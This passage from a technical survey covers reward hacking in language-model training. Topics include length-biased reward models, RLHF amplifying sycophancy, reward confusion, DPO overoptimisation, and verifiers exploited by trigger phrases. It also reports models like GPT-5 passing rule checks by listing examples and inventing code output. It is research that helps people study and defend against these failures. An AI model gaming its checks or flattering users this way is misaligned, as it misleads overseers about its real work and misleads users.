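*Outer vs inner misalignment* also suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If a few easy corrections would have had a large effect, that is clear evidence that the reward was at fault. By this measure the coding run is a reward failure, because marking down wrong programs that passed the short tests would remove the incentive to write them. The leak is also a reward failure if the grader can recognise copying. CoinRun is not, because no change in the rewards for the same moves would favour the coin over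 the wall.

Sometimes nobody knows the training rewards well enough to tell which bracket a failure belongs in, as with InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful questions, so that "provide an informative answer" fitted nearly all the examples. If they are right, the failure belongs in the second bracket, but if the labellers preferred such advice, it belongs in the first. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy, with some labellers for and some against, which would put part of the failure in each bracket.

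*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, another forum essay, traces such disputes to an unstated division of labour between the reward function and the training process. In its example, people feel that a narrow system should learn to avoid kidnapping without being told, but that a very general system's reward has to cover it. The essay proposes defining the division explicitly. It would help if developers wrote down what the true reward covers before calculating a split. Otherwise, the people who built the scorer and the people who chose the training problems can each define the fault as the other's.

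### One failure or two

Shah and colleagues separate the two failures using three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they use to train the system, and the revealed objective that best describes its behaviour. Specification gaming is a difference between the ideal and design objectives, where the feedback is incorrect. Goal misgeneralisation is a difference between the design and revealed objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction. Its example of a badly specified goal is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

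Lambert draws a similar distinction between overfitting and overoptimisation. In overfitting, training accuracy rises while accuracy on held-out examples of the same task falls. In overoptimisation, the policy improves at the proxy objective, but the proxy "was never quite right". In the identity, overfitting by the policy falls in the second bracket and overoptimisation in the first. A reward model can also overfit, which Lambert lists among the sources of error in RLHF. This is a failure to generalise too, but its effect on the policy's training reward appears as scorer's error, so the mechanism alone doesn't determine the bracket.

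The best reason to keep the failures apart is that each can occur without the other. Best-of-n sampling overoptimises a reward model without training the policy, so the policy can't have learned a spurious pattern. Conversely, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once it knew all the variables. The experiment used no reward, so a faulty reward model can't have caused the error.

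Another of their experiments changes only the inputs. An agent in a grid earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. One version trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. An agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The reward rule was the same and correct for all three, so the difference must come from the situations they trained in. Langosco and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they moved the coin in 2% of training levels.

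Other researchers see overfitting and overoptimisation as a single phenomenon. Gao and colleagues suggest that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the actual objective includes generalisation. They also consider causal Goodhart closely related to observational overfitting, the reliance on scoreboards and moving clouds that Song and colleagues studied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, likewise describes overfitting as overoptimisation in supervised learning. Deng and Yang (2024) build on a remark in another blog post, *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, that shortcut learning in classifiers is closely related to reward hacking.

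There are good reasons for this view. In both failures, training selects for a measurable proxy for what the designers want, and the proxy can diverge from what they want as training continues. A developer who watches only the training curve can't distinguish the two failures.

Gao and colleagues' remark is compatible with the identity because they use "proxy" more broadly, to mean the average score on the training samples. They are therefore describing the whole left-hand side, while those who split the gap are describing the two brackets on the right.

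Wang and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2026 with their proxy compression hypothesis, arguing that reward hacking results from compressing a rich human objective into a simple score. Compression puts different behaviours into the same "equivalence class", such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that end in the same answer. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever behaviour in the class is easiest to produce, and the policy and scorer may adapt to each other in ways that keep the scorer from telling these behaviours apart. On this account, a verifier that checks only final answers is less safe than it seems, because it ignores how the model reached them.

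The hypothesis explains the leaked answers well, at least if the true reward includes sound reasoning. Copying an answer takes little effort and earns the same point as solving the problem. The hypothesis also gives a reason to expect the same trouble from reward models, AI judges and unit tests, which researchers might study separately if they strictly divided the problem into two failures.

Compression explains CoinRun much less well. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level also earn the same score in training, but compression didn't cause this, because the designers' full objective would have rewarded both equally on those levels. The agent that collected shields is similar in that always preferring shields works well while monsters are around. In both cases, training lacked a situation in which the two strategies lead to different results.

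The dispute is therefore partly about words, and the practical question is what "improve the proxy" should mean. In Gao and colleagues' wide sense, adding maths problems without leaked answers improves the proxy, because it makes the training samples more like the problems that matter. In the narrow sense, improving the proxy means building a better scorer, which would close 0.02 of the maths model's 0.50 gap if only the final answer counts.

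## Spurious patterns inside the reward itself

The maths model's spurious pattern lay in its problems, but such a pattern can also lie in the scorer. A reward model is a network trained on a limited set of examples, so it can pick up a spurious pattern much as the CoinRun agent did, and policy training then rewards that pattern directly. In the previous section's two-term split, the damage appears as scorer's error.

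### Reward models that favour long answers

The best-studied pattern is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and measured lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

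| Dataset | Pairs in which the preferred response is the longer one | Correlation of score with length | Average length before and after PPO | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The preference data only slightly favour longer responses, but the scores follow length closely. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average scores before and after PPO within each bin. A policy that had only learned to write more would gain nothing within the bins. On WebGPT, 0.02 of the 0.82-point gain came from within the bins. This figure is rough because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the within-bin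 share of the gain rose to 15%.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers over the starting policy's in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, training on the length formula scored one point higher than training on the reward model. Any preference the panel has for long answers can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons, though those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length.

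The reward models gave most training pairs nearly equal scores. In most of the few pairs they separated confidently, they preferred the longer answer, and this was also true of most of the confident pairs they got wrong. This suggests that length was the easy feature to learn, as the yellow colour was for the maze agent. Length is not wholly spurious, since a longer answer can contain more information. If people chose longer answers because they were more informative, every label was correct, but the reward model still learned to score length instead of information.

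Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a recent preference dataset. On a benchmark of paired responses, it picked the better one 91.3% of the time for easy items but 41.3% of the time for hard ones, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. Guessing would give 50%.

### Amplified errors and new errors

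A reward model has its length bias before policy training begins. Optimisation makes the overrated responses more common without adding to the error on any one response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Its main result follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$.

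Let $a$ be 1 for a response that agrees with the user and 0 for any other, let $p$ be the share of agreeing responses under the starting policy, and write $\eta = 1/\beta$ for the optimisation pressure. The share after training is

$$p(\eta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[a\,e^{\eta r}]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\eta r}]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the starting policy. Differentiating at $\eta = 0$ gives

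$$p'(0) = \mathbb{E}_0[a r] - \mathbb{E}_0[a]\,\mathbb{E}_0[r] = p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})$$

The middle expression is the covariance between agreeing and the score. Light training therefore makes the policy more sycophantic exactly when agreeing responses score higher on average than other responses under the starting policy.

The difference in score can be very small. Suppose half the starting policy's responses agree with the user, and annotators prefer an agreeing response to another one 55% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly gives agreeing responses a lead of 0.2 points. If scores vary in no other way, the best policies are:

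| Weight of the KL penalty ($\beta$) | Share of agreeing responses | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.60 |

As in the earlier example of a model with two equally likely answers, the KL divergence here can't exceed 0.69 nats, so a KL budget of a few nats, which might protect against strange outputs, would not prevent this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports experiments in which such differences in score were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration.

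Other errors appear only on unfamiliar outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds used in pre-training and in fine-tuning on preferences. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference data, with a standard deviation of roughly one point or less. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. Policy training made their rankings diverge further. The scores of unfamiliar responses depended on the seeds because the preference data left them largely undetermined.

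Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models shared some errors regardless of the seed. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. Summaries became too long when the training data rewarded quality and too short when it rewarded factual consistency. Combining several reward models reduced the errors that varied with the seed but did not remove the shared ones.

Agreement between seeds is therefore a rough sign of an error's source, though models can also have the same fault because they share an architecture or pre-training text. The source matters before training starts, because developers who check a reward model on the starting policy's own answers can find a length bias but not an error on a kind of answer that the policy doesn't yet write.

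### Reward confusion

A reward model can also learn a spurious pattern that causes no errors on its training data. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid games to study this under controlled conditions. "Offline" means the preferences compare runs recorded in advance.

In three of the games, an agent must walk to a goal square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water coincides with success. A reward model that gives still water a high score can rank these recordings correctly, but a policy trained on it can earn the same score by stopping anywhere.

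Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds. In a version with a row of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning averaged a true return of 8.70 (standard deviation 12.83), while a method that chose more informative recordings for comparison averaged 17.65 (standard deviation 1.97). They attribute the difference mainly to how often the reward model settled on the spurious goal. The evidence for their method is modest, with five runs and p-values as high as 0.1. The large spread under ordinary preference learning is more useful here, because it means that whether the learned reward was usable could depend on the seed.

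The water games use the same environment for training and testing, so new inputs can't explain the failures. The other three games are harder to interpret because the policy may also have contributed to the failures. In those games, the goal's position or colour followed a pattern in 90% of training levels but varied freely in the test levels.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in simulated robots, even with more than 50,000 comparisons per task. For a robot that feeds a person with a spoon, let $y$ be the spoon's distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward includes a term like $-|y|$. The learned reward behaved more like $-y$, which equals $-|y|$ in front of the face, where nearly all the recorded runs took place. Ten centimetres past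 the mouth, $-|y|$ is −10 and $-y$ is +10, so the robot earned a higher score for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

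In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher. So the training algorithm had successfully optimized the reward, and the fault lay in the reward.

Tien and colleagues also tested the effect of irrelevant inputs. The reaching arm's true reward depends on distance to the target and effort, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. With these extra inputs, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Removing them greatly improved the policy and kept it much closer, in KL divergence, to the behaviour in the preference data. A spurious pattern in the preference data led to reward-model degradation because pursuing the pattern took the policy into situations that the comparisons did not cover.

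Tien and colleagues distinguish reward confusion from goal misgeneralisation, in which the true reward is present throughout the policy's training. Both failures begin with a learner that can't tell a cause from something that accompanies it. In reward confusion, that learner is the reward model. Giving the policy more varied situations would not help, because the learned reward would score those wrongly too.

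### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference data without building a reward model first. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that rescales the probabilities for prompt $x$. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO adjusts $\pi$ so that the remaining term, the implicit reward, predicts people's choices.

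*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that direct alignment algorithms can overoptimise even though the policy never queries a separate scorer on new outputs. The experiments used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL budget grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With large budgets, the win rate was often highest after training on a quarter of the data.

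The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, also fits these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't determine the exact formula.

For each trained model, the researchers measured how much of the variation in implicit reward a response's length could explain. The share was largest for the smallest model, and for every model it was larger when the KL budget was small. The paper suggests that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or a small KL budget.

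If overoptimisation caused the reliance on length, that reliance should grow with the KL budget, but it was strongest in the policies that had moved least. Correcting for length also failed to remove the later fall in quality and may have worsened it. The two problems therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

One explanation for the fall is that preference data leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and the data contain two comparisons of the first two, with opposite results. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, whatever the probability of the third, which nobody has judged. A policy that gives the responses 50%, 50% and almost 0% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90%. In a small simulated decision tree, all three training methods moved substantial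 probability to sequences absent from the data.

In DPO, you can't separate the scorer from the policy. The implicit reward is high for exactly those responses that the policy favours more than it did at the start of training, so the two can't conflict, and you can't replace one while holding the other fixed. An independent judge can still measure the scorer's error and the failure to generalize to new prompts.

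The right repair depends on whether the labels are wrong or cases are missing. If annotators chose long answers that the designers consider worse, the labels need changing. If the labels are right but the data contain too few short answers that beat long ones, or no comparisons of the kind of response the policy now writes, the developers need more data. The same distinction applies to separately trained reward models, where it is easier to overlook because developers focus on the model rather than its data.

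### Random verifier errors

Verifiers usually follow fixed rules or are trained in other ways, so they don't necessarily learn a bias from preference data. They can still be biased, but the bias matters only if the policy can exploit it.

Consider random errors, which depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

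$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a share $q$ of a large group is correct, the group's average reward is $\rho^+ + Jq$. Subtracting it gives the average advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

$$\text{correct: } J(1-q), \qquad \text{wrong: } -Jq$$

A perfect verifier would give $1 - q$ and $-q$, so random errors multiply the learning signal by $J$. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7 and the signal is 70% as strong. At $J = 0$ the verifier gives no information, and below zero it trains the policy toward wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal further.

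Gupta and Joshi report experiments that broadly agree. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed ($J = 0.2$), compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When 50% were reversed ($J = 0$), it learned nothing.

But $J$ does not fully determine the result of training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed. In a coding experiment with $J$ at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when the verifier erred mostly by accepting wrong programs and 16.0 when it erred mostly by rejecting correct ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

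### Errors that the policy can exploit

Systematic errors depend on some property of the question or the response, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the error rate can change during training even if the verifier stays the same. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

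Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a variant of GRPO, and then measured how often a single answer to a new problem was correct:

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
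| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words earned the same reward, but the models behaved differently with each. To use "Certainly", a model only had to open its usual solution with that word. It kept most of its arithmetic, but soon nearly every response earned a point, so learning stopped early. Models rewarded for "python" began to write code that nobody ran and to invent its output. Training reinforced this habit, and it displaced the arithmetic.

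To predict which triggers do this kind of damage, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage: the average advantage that responses containing it would have earned from a perfect verifier. It measures how well the accompanying behaviour suits the real task. It does not measure what the trigger pays, since every trigger earns the full reward. They then trained one model for each of about 60 three-word phrases that the starting policy already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

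| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A clean verifier gave about 0.9. Phrases that appeared with good solutions spread and made training plateau early. A rarer phrase that appeared with bad solutions died out because correct answers without it also earned points. The common phrase that appeared with bad solutions took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

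Conditional advantage and initial frequency both matter, but developers need to look at them separately. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results by saying that the damage follows the product of the two, but a single product doesn't capture them. The product is positive for both plateaus, slightly negative for the harmless phrase and about twice as negative for the collapse, so the harmless case lies between two kinds of harm.

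The verifier's overall error rate was an even poorer guide. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the final policy was worse. They suggest that the one-sided verifier taught the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate. Another model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", and the planted error did not harm it.

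Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English did not cause collapse. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that these errors were injected, whereas the false positives in a deployed test suite are persistent and task-specific. Some natural errors are just as exploitable. In one run reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a language-model judge tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning, and by the end 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, in the run with incomplete unit tests described earlier, the policy never found a way to exploit the gaps. An incomplete test for one problem doesn't reward a phrase or habit that also works on other problems.

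### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Sometimes a verifier has no odd trigger and applies its rule correctly, but the rule checks too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must write a logical rule that explains the labels. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the model's rule to the given trains and checks that it labels each one correctly.

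An answer that just lists the trains, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound", passes this check without stating any rule. GPT-5 mini gave such answers. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule like "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1, or car 2_1", where each car belongs to one particular train.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists by checking each answer twice, once on the original puzzle and once on a logically equivalent copy in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours, lengths and other attributes. A rule about red cars works on both puzzles, while a list of the old names fails on the copy. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes only the first check. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models.

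Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano, the smallest in its family, produced 368 shortcuts, including 184 on the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 produced 4. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and over 80 at high. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without verifiable rewards produced none.

This comparison alone is weak evidence that RLVR caused the shortcuts, because the researchers had to assume how the closed models were trained. Two of the three open OLMo models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts, and the third, which had more RLVR training, produced 13.

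Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with a stricter verifier that used renamed puzzles. With the usual verifier, the rewards on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the reward on original puzzles kept rising while the reward on renamed puzzles levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Only the verifier differed, so it caused the gap, at least for this model and this kind of puzzle.

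Listing the trains, like copying a maths answer, earns the model the point without the intended work. But a copied answer can be identical to an honestly calculated one, whereas a list of trains is visibly different from a rule. The puzzle's instructions require a rule that captures the underlying pattern, so the list is a wrong answer and the verifier errs in accepting it.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. Suppose every eastbound train in a puzzle happens to have both a red car and a short car, no westbound train has either, and only the red car matters for trains outside the puzzle. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a short car" passes both checks. Because it is a real rule that fits every example, a stricter check on the same trains would not reject it. To rule it out, the designers would need to add a westbound train with a short car and no red one.

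## Gains under random rewards

In both failures, the training reward rises but performance on the real task does not improve with it. In a 2025 experiment, by contrast, the reward was a coin toss, so its average could not rise, but the model's score on a maths benchmark did.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 300 steps. The runs differed only in the rule that decided which responses earned a point. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems.

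| What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer, on questions where that most common answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Changing the probability of a random reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% changed how soon the gain appeared, but the gain was still 15 to 20 points. When no response was ever rewarded, the model did not change.

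Shao and colleagues repeated the runs on eight other models and found that the effect depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly gained from every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models barely improved under the uninformative rewards, and some got worse.

Under the formula for random verifier errors, a model should learn nothing from rewards assigned by coin toss. A coin toss accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects half of all correct ones, so $J$ is zero. Shao and colleagues reject the explanation that models improve because most of the rewarded responses happen to be correct. GRPO compares each response with its group, so if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

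### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues propose instead that a detail of GRPO strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO can make several small updates from one batch of responses. To limit how far these move the policy, it computes for each token the ratio $r$ of its probability under the updated policy to its probability when the policy wrote the batch. The objective for a token with advantage $A$ is

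$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Under random rewards, the advantage is as likely to be $+a$ as $-a$. The slope of the objective in $r$ gives the push on the token's probability:

| Ratio $r$ | Push if $A = +a$ | Push if $A = -a$ | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | $+a$ | 0 | $+a/2$ |
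| 0.8 to 1.2 | $+a$ | $-a$ | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | $-a$ | $-a/2$ |

On average, clipping pulls a token back towards its old probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through the effect on a likely token. If its old probability was 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls the token down and its average effect is upward or zero. A token that started at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates can cross either one. Clipping therefore favours tokens that were already likely.

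Reinforcing a model's likely behaviour helps only if that behaviour is good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

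Shao and colleagues also induced the habit directly. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. Rewarding any response that contained "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. The same reward caused arithmetic performance to collapse in the two models that Egashira and colleagues trained. This fits Egashira and colleagues' idea of conditional advantage, since code accompanied good solutions in the Qwen2.5-Math models and bad ones in the models they trained.

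Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested clipping by switching it off in three ways. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the rise in code use and accuracy. Results without clipping varied widely between random seeds, and slides presenting the paper report little or no average improvement.

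### Problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that MATH-500 was in the model's pretraining data, so they gave each model the first 60% of a problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a May 2025 benchmark newer than both models, neither model completed any problem.

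This is strong evidence that the model had seen the problems, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by retrieving the answers. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the model on problems it could not have seen, using long arithmetic expressions generated by a program, 700 for training and 300 for testing. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, its results were unstable and did not reliably improve. When wrong answers were rewarded, its performance collapsed.

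However, the comparison changes the task as well as the leak. Long sums with decimal answers differ from competition-style problems, and the model may have no strong, useful habit on them for clipping to amplify. Wu and colleagues report that typical token probabilities were around 0.5 on the ten-step sums, where clipping does little to raise them. On MATH-500, they expect clipping to strengthen memorised answers, which are already likely. Contamination and clipping can therefore both contribute to the gains, if the model has memorised leaked answers and clipping makes them more likely.

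The model may also remember benchmark problems without remembering their exact text. Shao and colleagues found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in the problems, but stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert, a co-author of the study, guesses that Qwen's developers trained on versions of the test questions with different numbers, which a search for exact copies would miss.

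### Whether clipping is strong enough

Chen, Li and colleagues argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that clipping has too small an effect to produce the gain. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also split the training objective into the part that would exist without clipping and the correction that clipping adds, and prove that, with their settings, the average size of the first part is at least 17 times that of the correction.

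The bound compares sizes, though, and under random rewards the larger part has no consistent direction. Random pushes partly cancel, so after $T$ updates their sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, while the sum of steady pushes grows in proportion to $T$. A steady push 17 times smaller than the noise would catch up after about 17² = 289 updates. The true ratio may be much larger than 17, and the push from clipping may not be steady, so this calculation doesn't establish the clipping explanation, but the theorem doesn't rule it out either.

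The experiments by Chen and colleagues raise a more serious objection. Runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, and runs with clipping could get worse, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues used the same settings as the earlier work, except that their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left performance flat, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. On a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO drifted towards options that were already likely, and the basic policy gradient did not. These results support the idea that GRPO is biased, but not that the bias reliably improves performance. Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth as large, smaller batches, shorter responses and different training problems, so their results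 are hard to compare with the others.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that strong models lose less from random marking. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. They define the damage as the advantage that correct marking would have given the correct responses, minus what the coin tosses gave them. The average damage is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

If $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, correct marking gives those $n$ responses a total advantage of $n(G-n)/G$. Random marking gives them no advantage on average, whatever their number, so their average loss is the full $n(G-n)/G$. For a group of 16, that is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it can't explain why they improve.

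They also report that the gains are not limited to Qwen. The accuracy of a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping. However, Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, gained much less. Contamination alone therefore probably doesn't produce the effect, but it may be necessary.

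### Memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the trained network. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers, its perplexity fell on MATH-500's answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. For Llama, both rose.

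Yan and colleagues then compared questions whose result had not changed with questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they treat as leaked. Restoring part of the original weights in layers 18 to 20 of the model cut accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86% and left the other questions almost unaffected. Restoring layers 21 and 22 lowered accuracy by 6 points. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

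The selection of leaked questions weakens this conclusion. In the same test, the original model already got 78% of them right, although they were supposed to be ones it failed. It may solve many of them on some attempts and not on others, whether or not it remembers them.

Yan and colleagues also built an audit from their findings. A simple classifier reads layer 19 and flags prompts that look leaked, and the audit halves the activity of 50 neurons on those prompts only. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and the model then lost 19 correct answers. It flagged none of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a newer competition, and none of 100 from LiveMathBench, so scores on both stayed the same.

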